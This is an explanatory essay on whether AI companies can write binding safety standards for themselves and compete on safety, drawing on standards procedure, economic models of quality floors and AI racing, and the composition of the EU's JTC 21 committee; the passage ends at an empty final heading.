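# Safety standards written by the companies they bind, and whether companies should compete on safety

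## What a safety standard is and why firms help write it

A safety standard is a document that sets out how a product must perform, how its maker must build it, or how a company must manage the hazards of its work. Governments write some standards. Private committees write many others, and the companies that must follow them usually sit on those committees. The practice is old. ASTM International, an American standards body whose texts federal agencies often use, was founded in 1898.

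In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that it was working with its rivals Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the AI industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). All three are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They modeled the planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a body run or funded by an industry that writes rules for its members and can discipline them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described plans to launch the new body by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, added that nobody had yet set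 out its enforcement powers.

A safety floor is the lowest level of safety at which anyone may sell or use a product, and it is the same for every firm. A company competes above the floor when it offers buyers more protection than the rules require, and below it when it saves money by selling a more dangerous product than its rivals would. Can firms write a floor that really binds them, and should they compete on safety above or below it?

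### What counts as a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two of the main international standards bodies, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi adopt this definition over a wider one that includes documents from business consortia and open-source communities. The narrower definition is more useful here because it requires a procedure that an outsider can inspect.

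A consensus standard is a technical document agreed on by a committee of interested parties, usually including the firms that will apply it, under rules that require general agreement rather than a bare majority. Many influential texts and products don't fit this definition. Nvidia's CUDA computing platform, which no committee voted on, became an industry standard because so many AI developers used it, as Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously*. A frontier developer's safety framework, the published document that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, doesn't fit either, because the company writes it and can rewrite it alone.

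The main worry about letting firms help write a standard that binds them is capture, where they shape it to serve themselves rather than the people it should protect. A captured standard may be too weak. It may also be needlessly expensive to meet, which helps established firms if they can afford it and newcomers can't.

### Results, designs and processes

A performance standard sets a required result and lets the producer choose how to achieve it. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) give the example of a limit on lead in food. A laboratory tests a representative sample, and its lead content must be below a set number of parts per million. A design standard specifies how a product must be built. One example is the specification for the USB-C connector, found on most new phones. Its purpose is compatibility, but a safety standard can dictate a shape or a part in the same way. Design standards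 are easy to check, sometimes with only a ruler, but they can rule out a better design that nobody has thought of yet. American trade law therefore tells federal agencies to develop standards from performance criteria rather than design criteria where appropriate.

A management standard specifies a process that a company must follow. An ordinary email or payroll provider, for example, is likely to be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. An auditor checks that the company has procedures for finding and treating security risks and that staff follow them, but a certified company can still have a break-in.

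That limitation matters a good deal for AI, where process standards are the easiest type to write. Pouget and his co-authors doubt that experts can set numerical limits for high-risk AI systems as they have for lead, because the field is too varied and lacks decades of experience with settled products. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) adds a technical reason. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a test must define acceptable variation before two laboratories can agree on a result. Bisconti and Galisai think standards can supply that definition. Until standards do, a developer could complete every step of a required process and still release a dangerous system.

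A standard's wording matters as much as its type. Bisconti and Galisai explain that in European standards "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so a clause saying that makers "should" test a product at full load does not require them to do it.

### From proposal to published text

In the United States, a standard typically starts with a proposal from industry, a government agency or another interested party. In the European Union, a harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission and is later cited in the EU's Official Journal. The request names the part of the law that needs technical detail and sets a delivery date. European standards organizations may refuse, but they usually accept, even when they doubt they can finish on time.

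A committee then takes up the work, and its make-up is the first safeguard against capture. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organizations that develop standards and approves individual texts as American National Standards. Under its rulebook, the *Essential Requirements*, committees must have a balance of interests. By ANSI's traditional test, no single interest category, such as producers, should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard. But Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, found that balance has no generally accepted definition and that practice varies, sometimes dramatically, among organizations. Serving on a committee also takes time and travel. Some developers pay for consumers to take part, but ANSI (2025) does not require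 it, though it has run a fund for consumer participation since May 2022.

In the European committee on AI, technical experts then write the draft in working groups. The standards organizations do not pay them, so somebody else generally does, often an employer with a stake in the outcome. Under a code of conduct, the experts are supposed to put the European interest ahead of the preferences of whoever pays them. Confidentiality rules forbid them to reveal the discussions, so outsiders have little way of telling whether they follow the code.

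The draft then goes out for comment. National standards bodies in Europe collect comments from companies, officials and civil society in their own countries and send them back, and these comments often conflict. The working group can look for a compromise or reject a comment outright, at the risk of a "no" vote later. It can also, as Pouget and colleagues describe, leave out the most controversial material. This is perhaps the least visible weakness of consensus, because the group can drop a disputed requirement without anyone having to argue for a lower level of safety.

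The vote follows the comments. ANSI's rules define consensus as substantial agreement among the affected interests, which means more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. The committee must also consider every objection and try to resolve it. In Europe the national bodies vote, and a "no" can send the text back for redrafting.

The standard is then published, often behind a paywall, since many standards bodies depend partly on sales for income. In the United States, ANSI's approval comes at about this point. Its reviewers assess evidence that the developer followed the procedures (ANSI, 2023), and appeals likewise depend on whether a comment received due process. Approval is therefore a reason to believe that the committee behaved properly, but it does not establish that the number in the standard is safe. In Europe, the Commission also compares the published text with its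 original request and with the law before citing the standard.

The last stage is revision. ANSI's rules call on developers to reaffirm, revise or withdraw a standard roughly every five years. A regulation that refers to a particular edition does not change when the committee issues a new one, so a regulator can go on enforcing an edition the committee has replaced.

### How a voluntary text gains force

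Companies adopt some standards unprompted. A cable maker, for example, will use a common design because it wants its cables to fit other companies' sockets. Companies have less reason to adopt safety standards on their own, because much of the harm from an unsafe product can fall on people other than its maker. Roberts and Ziosi observe that standards for such harms typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial incentives before companies will adopt them. These incentives can arise in several ways, and more than one can apply to the same standard.

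A voluntary standard becomes binding most directly when a legislature or agency incorporates it into a rule by reference. Compliance is then compulsory, even if the publisher calls the standard "strictly voluntary", as ASTM International does. This is awkward because a private organization then owns the copyright in part of the law. American rules require the text to be reasonably available to the people it affects, but not necessarily free online.

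European law usually takes a softer approach, the presumption of conformity. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities and courts presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. Bisconti and Galisai stress that this effect comes from the standard's citation in the Official Journal, not from the standard itself. Citation shifts the burden of evidence, because the company can point to the shared method instead of defending its own in detail. A company may still ignore the standard and argue from the legal text, though few will want to.

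Regulators can also accept a standard as a means of compliance. The regulator sets a general requirement and accepts a particular method, often taken from an industry standard, as one way to show that a firm has met it. A firm can use another method if it can persuade the regulator of that method's merits.

Buyers and insurers can also press companies to follow a standard. A large buyer can refuse to deal with suppliers who lack a certificate, which in some sectors changes the behaviour of the whole supply chain. Roberts and Ziosi expect less of this in AI, because the customers are spread across so many industries that few could dictate terms to a developer. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that don't comply, or charge them more. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization, is named after the fire insurers who backed it in the 1890s.

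An industry standard also matters in negligence cases, where the judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care and can treat the standard as evidence of what reasonable care looks like. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the voluntary text leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 could help courts tell recklessness from a true accident, because it puts agreed practices on record. It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business conduct, might act against a company that breaks a public promise. In American courts, following common practice helps a defendant but does not guarantee that it will avoid liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working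 radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the trade did not supply them either.

### Why governments prefer private standards

In the United States, it is official policy for federal agencies to use privately written standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 made law a policy that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had already set. The current version of that policy, *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), keeps a "strong preference" for consensus standards over standards the government writes for itself, in both regulation and purchasing.

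An agency may depart from this preference where no consensus standard exists, or where using one would be unlawful or impractical. Using a standard counts as impractical if it would serve the agency's purpose less well than an alternative would. An agency may also add its own requirements to a private standard. It can therefore require more than the industry's standard does, though it has to report its reasons when it sets a consensus standard aside. The circular gives agencies little help in recognising a standard that requires too little. When some commenters asked how it treats standards that deliberately exceed a minimum threshold, the Office of Management and Budget replied that it did not regard them as different from any others. The circular also does not favour certification by an outside body over a supplier's own declaration that it complies.

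The first argument for letting companies write safety standards is that, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* puts it, developers of frontier AI understand their systems in ways that regulators and outsiders may not. A government rule that prescribed every safeguard could also soon be obsolete. Mueller and Yoo add that private standards adapt faster and cross borders more easily than legislation. They argue that critics should compare private standards with the regulation that governments actually produce rather than with a perfect regulator, though they do not claim that private standards are ideal. Supporters can also say that firms will more willingly follow a rule they helped write, since they have already judged it workable.

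The argument from knowledge is the strongest of these, and the one from speed is weaker. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards to support the EU's AI Act by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that date, and by May 2025, according to press reports, most of the texts were not expected until after August 2026, when the legal duties were then due to begin. Three companies could surely write faster than a committee drawn from all of Europe, but only by leaving out most of the people the balance rules are meant to include.

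Companies' willingness to comply is also doubtful. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who reported that few companies adopt international standards other than ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI. One reason the experts gave was that industry consortia and government institutes publish their own overlapping documents, so a company can choose among them.

The case against letting companies write safety standards is that the people who know the most also have the most to gain. Mueller and Yoo concede that those with the deepest technical expertise frequently have interests that diverge from the public good. Critics of the European system complain that well-resourced technology companies dominate it. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with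 those laboratories, but people who don't have raised similar suspicions. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging".

Engineers from the firms should help write safety standards because they have the expertise, but their employers should not have the final say on how much danger the public should accept, because that is not an engineering question. Regulators can also sit on the committees that write standards and remain independent of them. In 2016, ASTM International counted more than 1,400 people from federal agencies on its technical committees.

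## When safety needs a common floor and when buyers can demand it

Some hazards don't need a common floor. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) points out that nobody would pay much for a car without working brakes. Carmakers therefore have good reason to fit them even without a rule. Competition produces safety in this way when buyers can see how safe a product is, suffer the harm themselves if it fails, and can switch to another seller, and when failures come soon enough for buyers to punish the firm responsible.

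### What buyers can and can't punish

The threat of losing customers can keep even an unscrupulous firm honest. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that managers place no value on honesty in itself and that customers who get a bad product buy elsewhere next time. The threat works only if buyers know who made the product and can choose another supplier, and if the firm would lose more in future profits than it would save by selling a bad product. A firm that would save $2 million by skipping tests and expects to lose $1 million in later profits will skip them.

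Some buyers, such as patients in an ambulance, can't compare providers or switch between them. Cox and Foster, who examined professional licensing for the FTC, give emergency care as a case where licensing may help, because the patient can't judge the treatment and a bad outcome could do great harm. They would still weigh that benefit against the higher prices that licensing usually brings.

Delay weakens the punishment too. If an insulation material causes disease thirty years after builders install it, the managers who chose it have probably retired and the firm may no longer exist. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) also points out that a lawsuit can't make a company pay more than it owns, so the company may give too little weight to a catastrophe whose cost would far exceed its assets.

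Buyers also have less reason to demand safety when the harm falls on other people. Askell and her co-authors mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. Economists call such harm to others a negative externality, and they expect firms to spend too little on preventing it because it doesn't lose them sales.

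One product can meet all four conditions for one hazard and none of them for another. A company that uses an AI model to process invoices will notice wrong totals within weeks and can change suppliers. The same company can't tell whether the model would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers, and it wouldn't pay for the damage from such an attack. Its business gives the developer a reason to get invoices right but almost no reason to protect the hospital. So it makes more sense to apply the conditions to each hazard than to AI as a whole.

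### Hidden quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after the American slang for bad cars, showed how badly a market can work when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold.

None does. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 1/2, which is worth 3/4 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. If the price falls to 3/4, owners of the better cars in that group withdraw them, the average drops to 3/8, and buyers will pay only 9/16. The same thing happens at any price.

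Testing that buyers can't verify has the same problem. A firm that does it gets the same price as a firm that doesn't, and most of the benefit goes to the whole industry's reputation. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and licensing, but he warns that the institutions that supply them can concentrate power, with ill effects of their own. That warning also applies to any safety body that a few large firms control.

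In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland asks what happens if the law sets a minimum quality for doctors and bars anyone below it. In his model, a good doctor can earn more in another occupation than a bad doctor can. Patients can't tell them apart, so both charge the same fee, and the good doctor leaves if the fee is too low. A good doctor who stayed would raise the average quality of care and therefore what patients would pay, but most of that gain would go to other doctors.

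Akerlof's numbers show how much a floor can achieve. Suppose an inspector bars all cars with a quality below 2/3. At a price of 2, the owners of all the remaining cars will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 4/3, which is worth 2 to a buyer, so two thirds of all cars are sold, where none were before. If buyers have enough money, this trade yields eight ninths of the gain possible if they could see quality for themselves. A floor of 1 would yield only three quarters of that possible gain, because it would also bar cars that buyers would have been glad to have.

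Leland concludes that a floor improves welfare in several cases, though it is not generally the best possible remedy. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, which works through his algebra, licensing helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, higher prices deter few of them, and better quality costs little to provide.

Leland then lets the profession set its own standard, and finds that it will probably be too high. A strict entry test limits competition and raises fees, which benefits a profession that wants to maximize its members' profits. Patients who would have accepted a cheaper, less skilled practitioner lose out. Healthcare Economist reports that the group may set the standard either too high or too low, but Leland's own summary mentions only the risk that it will be too high.

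Michael Metzger's later working paper for the FTC makes these results less general. He agreed that hidden quality generally creates a lemons market but found that a minimum standard may or may not help. He found that if suppliers' opportunity costs (what they give up by staying in the market) fall rather than rise, quality is not always too low and licensing is not always desirable. Hidden quality alone therefore doesn't justify a minimum standard.

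Sellers who choose their own test may also prefer an undemanding one. *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, studies sellers who can pay for a test and then decide whether to disclose the result. It finds that pass/fail certificates will probably dominate, and that a planner acting for society could do better by raising the pass mark. Leland's profession gains by keeping competitors out, whereas these sellers only want a certificate that helps them sell. An industry's power to exclude newcomers is therefore a clue to whether its standards will be too strict or too lax.

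Firms sometimes have good reason to create and enforce a standard themselves. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, Gehrig and Jost (1995) found that, for goods whose quality buyers discover only through use, the incentive to form a self-regulatory organization weakens as its membership grows and as monitoring becomes more expensive. Frontier AI has few developers, which favours self-regulation, but checking what their models can do is difficult and expensive.

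### Competition above the floor

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that a floor encourages even firms that already meet it to improve their products. For example, two makers of bicycle helmets might sell a basic model and an excellent one, keeping the difference in quality large because similar helmets would force them to compete harder on price. A floor makes the basic firm improve its helmet. The better firm then has a closer rival, so it improves its own helmet to restore some of the difference.

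In Ronnen's model, a minimum quality standard narrows the quality gap between sellers. The high-quality seller can't restore the whole gap, so prices fall relative to quality, every consumer gains, and more people buy. Ronnen adds that the case for a minimum standard is even stronger for safety products, because their use also protects other people.

This result depends on how firms compete. In Ronnen's model, firms compete on price, and better quality raises only their fixed costs, such as design. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) studied firms that choose how much to produce and found that even a mild floor reduces total welfare. In *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Napel and Oldehaver (2009) explain that such firms are under less pressure to undercut each other, so a floor does less to lower prices. Consumers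 as a group still gain, but less than the firms lose.

Their calculations also suggest that for every unit of quality the floor adds to the weaker product, the better firm adds at most about 0.055 units to its own. But they find that a floor can make it harder for these firms to collude, which reduces the welfare loss and may outweigh it. It is unclear which model fits AI, since developers set prices but must also commit to computing capacity in advance. Napel and Oldehaver's measure of welfare counts only profits and consumers' gains, so a floor that protects outsiders may be worthwhile even where they find a loss.

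Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends an enforceable baseline for AI and a market that rewards firms for exceeding it. Ronnen's model partly supports this combination, but buyers in the model can see the quality of what they are buying. Safety ratings give car buyers similar information. Without a safety measure that buyers can trust, an AI developer would gain little commercially from exceeding the baseline.

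### Two firms and the people outside them

In an invented example where outsiders bear the harm, two firms each earn 10 from an AI system before paying for safety tests, which cost 2. If only one firm skips testing, it reaches the market sooner and takes 4 from its rival. Each untested system carries an expected harm to outsiders of 10, such as a 1% chance of 1,000 in harm, while a tested system carries none.

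| What the firms do | Each firm's profit | Each firm's profit with a shared reputation | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| One skips testing | 14 for the firm that skips, 4 for its rival | 11 for the firm that skips, 1 for its rival | 10 |
| Both skip testing | 10 | 4 | 20 |

In the first version, a firm earns more by skipping tests whatever its rival does: 14 rather than 8 if the rival tests, and 10 rather than 4 if the rival skips too. Both firms therefore skip and earn 10 each. A floor that made both test would leave each with 8, so they would lobby together against it, even though it would cost them only 4 in total and spare outsiders 20 in harm. If the law made each firm pay for the harm its own system caused, both would test without a floor, because a firm that skipped while its rival tested would earn 4 instead of 8.

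Now suppose each untested system also reduces both firms' expected earnings by 3 through lost reputation, because the public blames the whole industry for an accident. Nuclear operators were in a similar position after the accident at Three Mile Island. If both AI firms skip testing, each earns 4, so both would welcome an enforced floor that let them earn 8. But a firm whose rival tests can still earn 11 by skipping, which is 3 more than it would earn by testing. A promise to test won't hold on its own, so the firms need a penalty larger than 3 for skipping.

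This pattern holds for any shared reputation loss between 1 and 6. If the loss is below 1, the firms would prefer no floor, and if it is above 6, each firm would test even without one.

Shared reputation can make firms want a common floor, but they still set it too low because they don't bear the harm to outsiders. Suppose the test misses a rarer fault that every system has. Each faulty system causes an expected loss of 4 to outsiders and 0.5 to each firm. A deeper test would remove the fault but cost each firm an extra 2. If both firms adopted it, each would pay 2 and save only 1, so they would vote against it, even though it would spare outsiders an expected loss of 8 at a total cost to the firms of 4.

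A captured standard can be too high in one respect, like the one Leland's profession sets, and too low in another, like the one these two firms set. This happens if it requires expensive paperwork but not the test that would protect the public. A standard's cost to the firms that follow it is therefore poor evidence of how well it protects the public.

### Racing to be first

In this example, a firm that skips testing takes a fixed 4 from its rival. In a race to build a very powerful technology, the prize for speed could be much larger. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled such a race between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability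 *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or stay completely safe if that formula gives 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving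 the enmity in the two-team case removes the risk.

If the two hostile teams in the race know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions: one team wins everything, safety only slows a team down, and each team chooses its safety level once. The model has no customers, courts or regulators. Askell and her co-authors question how much being first matters, since later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and AI development may have no finish line. They also point out that drug companies gain from reaching the market quickly but don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make these companies bear more of the cost of failure.

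### When firms will cooperate

Askell and colleagues treat safety as a collective action problem, in which firms would all do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. Here, cooperating means developing AI responsibly, and firms can do that while still competing on everything else. A firm should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *p* is the chance it gives to its rival's cooperating. Its payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect.

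The paper identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each changes one term of this inequality:

- High trust raises *p*.
- Shared upside raises *a*, the value of cooperating together.
- Low exposure raises *b*, so that being the only careful firm costs less. OpenAI gives the example of the EU's ban on lead solder in electronics. A manufacturer that kept using lead could not sell there, so it posed little threat to those that had switched.
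- Low advantage reduces *c*, the reward for cheating a careful rival.
- Shared downside reduces *d*, the value of the outcome in which nobody is careful.

In the invented example with shared reputation, *a* is 8, *b* is 1, *c* is 11 and *d* is 4. Testing leaves a firm 3 worse off whatever the value of *p*, so trust alone doesn't make testing worthwhile. Public commitments and meetings between companies would help only if something else, such as a fine, first made testing worthwhile for a firm whose rival also tests.

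Researchers have begun to study the same problem in experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. The game lasts at least five rounds, and after that each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last. Unsafe development always earns more in the current round, but it increases the company's own risk of losing everything at the end, including the prize.

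*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what two companies would choose if each had to be always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe companies face less than about a 51.5% chance of losing everything, both choose to be unsafe. Between 51.5% and about 92%, it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe, so each company's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Firms in this game may therefore accept even odds of their own ruin, and those odds don't account for harm to outsiders. The experiment also linked unsafe choices to falling behind, which suggests that the losing firm may be under the most pressure to break a voluntary agreement.

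### What newer models add

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in safety research, rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and they can restrain themselves without a regulator. In between, either outcome is possible. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so a danger that is small for them and large for everyone else would not slow them.

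Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safer, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what they learn. AI companies release new models repeatedly and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react to one another seems more realistic. A floor for frontier AI would probably work better if it required firms to disclose what their unreleased models can do.

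*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race with a common rule by modeling the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and risk would fall much less.

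Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so they are assumptions rather than findings, and his comparison between policies is more useful. In his baseline, labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety research. Forcing every lab to spend 25% while they keep racing would still leave a 53.6% chance of catastrophe. A floor that binds every firm can still do too little if it regulates safety spending when the main danger comes from speed. His common rule also leaves out consumers' gains and outsiders' losses, so even the pace that is best for the labs may be wrong for society.

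Which firms a floor covers also matters. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it provides.

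*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also distinguishes the developer of a general-purpose model from the specialists who adapt it, and treats regulation as a minimum level of safety investment. As its title suggests, a weak minimum can do harm. For example, a developer might do less about safety problems if it expects the rules to make specialists fix them later. A minimum that covers only the finished product, such as a medical chatbot, could therefore leave out the company best placed to make the underlying model safe.

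## Who writes the standard and how votes and staffing shape it

The committee that writes a consensus standard decides whether its minimum requirements apply to the developer of an AI model or only to the maker of the finished product. To judge whose view will prevail, an outsider can look at who sits on the committee, who pays for the members' time, who writes the first draft, who can block the text and who defines its terms. Companies can gain influence in each of these ways without breaking any rules.

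A well-documented example in AI is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. It writes the harmonised standards for what the EU's AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as AI used in schools, workplaces and courts. Because of the presumption of conformity, most companies selling these systems in the EU will probably follow its standards.

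### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, compiled its own. The list has 143 people, some found by searching LinkedIn for mentions of the committee and others linked to it by posts or conference profiles.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
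| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives came from American corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. More than half came from European companies, but most of those companies had only one representative.

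The list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That seems too confident, since consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients that way. Still, if the committee had 200 members and everyone missing from the list came from outside industry, companies and consultancies would hold 39% of the seats.

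The European Commission at first conceded that industry had a majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, it said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025, but didn't give the figures or say how many experts had answered. The results are on a platform that the public can't use.

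The two counts may not conflict. If the 24 consultants on the campaigners' list described themselves as independent, only 38% of the people on it would count as industry. A consultant's independence depends on who pays them, and consultants on the committee don't have to declare their clients publicly.

Each national standards body that votes on a draft decides its position in a "mirror committee", where industry is also heavily represented. Kroet reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that 56% of the experts on the French committee, 50% on the British and 58% on the Dutch represent corporate interests. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only two people from civil society among the 89 British members.

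### Who pays and who drafts

A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and send an employee through each. In JTC 21 meetings, participants learn only each speaker's name and country. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organization BEUC, saw an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company in another country. A chair looking for consensus could easily have mistaken one company's view for that of seven countries, though the employees may have sincerely agreed with one another.

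These accounts come from interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. A campaign group chose the interviewees, several of whom were anonymous. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, is a stronger witness because he had no obvious reason to criticise the process. He said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilise everything they can.

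The EU tries to narrow that gap by funding four organizations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in standards work. According to the European Commission, their grants total about €4.2 million a year on average, including €366,000 for the trade unions. These grants have to cover all their standards work, of which AI is only a small part.

Time matters most in drafting. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, explained that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and will have less to change if the final standard stays close to that policy.

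More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled texts from ISO and IEC. Interviewees thought that large technology companies were even more dominant in those two bodies than in JTC 21. Seven of the international texts had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies. The four publicly funded organizations have no automatic right to take part at ISO and IEC, and taking part would require roughly twice the resources.

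Public-interest groups and small firms hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards, one of the four, leads the JTC 21 working group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions' representative leads the task group on inclusiveness.

### Who can block

Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but ISO and IEC's definition rules out sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This gives a determined minority something close to a veto.

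In an invented example, nine committee members each want a standard to require a different amount of safety testing, from 10 hours to 90 in steps of 10. There is no standard yet, so the requirement stays at zero if they fail to agree. Each member prefers whichever outcome is closer to their own number. By majority vote, the committee would settle on 50, the middle number. If everyone has to agree, the member who wants 10 hours will reject anything above 20, because zero is closer to 10. The committee can therefore require at most 20 hours, although seven of its nine members want more.

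If the committee can overrule two objectors, it can reach 50 again. The members who want 10 and 20 would object, but the member who wants 30 would accept anything up to 60. So it helps a company to have several representatives on the committee, because several objectors, unlike one, look like an important part of the interests concerned.

The result also depends on what happens if the committee fails to agree. Suppose a public authority will then impose 60 hours. The member who wants 10 can no longer gain by blocking a number below 60, and the member who wants 90 will block any such number, so the standard will be 60 whether the committee agrees on it or the authority imposes it. Real committees bargain over many clauses at once, but they too will produce weaker standards if the members who want the weakest requirements benefit from deadlock.

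### Who defines the terms

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An unnamed expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to meet this requirement with ISO/IEC 42001, the existing management standard for AI. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the new quality management standard.

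The problem was that "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organization, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified disabled applicants, and fixing it would cost more than the company expects to lose in fines and sales. A manager could record this as an acceptable business risk under the ISO/IEC 42001 definition, but under the AI Act's definition the harm to the applicants counts even if it costs the company nothing.

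The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. According to the unnamed expert, JTC 21 then agreed to go through the text line by line, departing from it only where it had to. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The expert also said that nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition until it came up in Europe, where it would have legal consequences. People have less reason to contest a voluntary text, so their agreement on one is weak evidence that it is fit to become law.

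### The standards at the end of 2026

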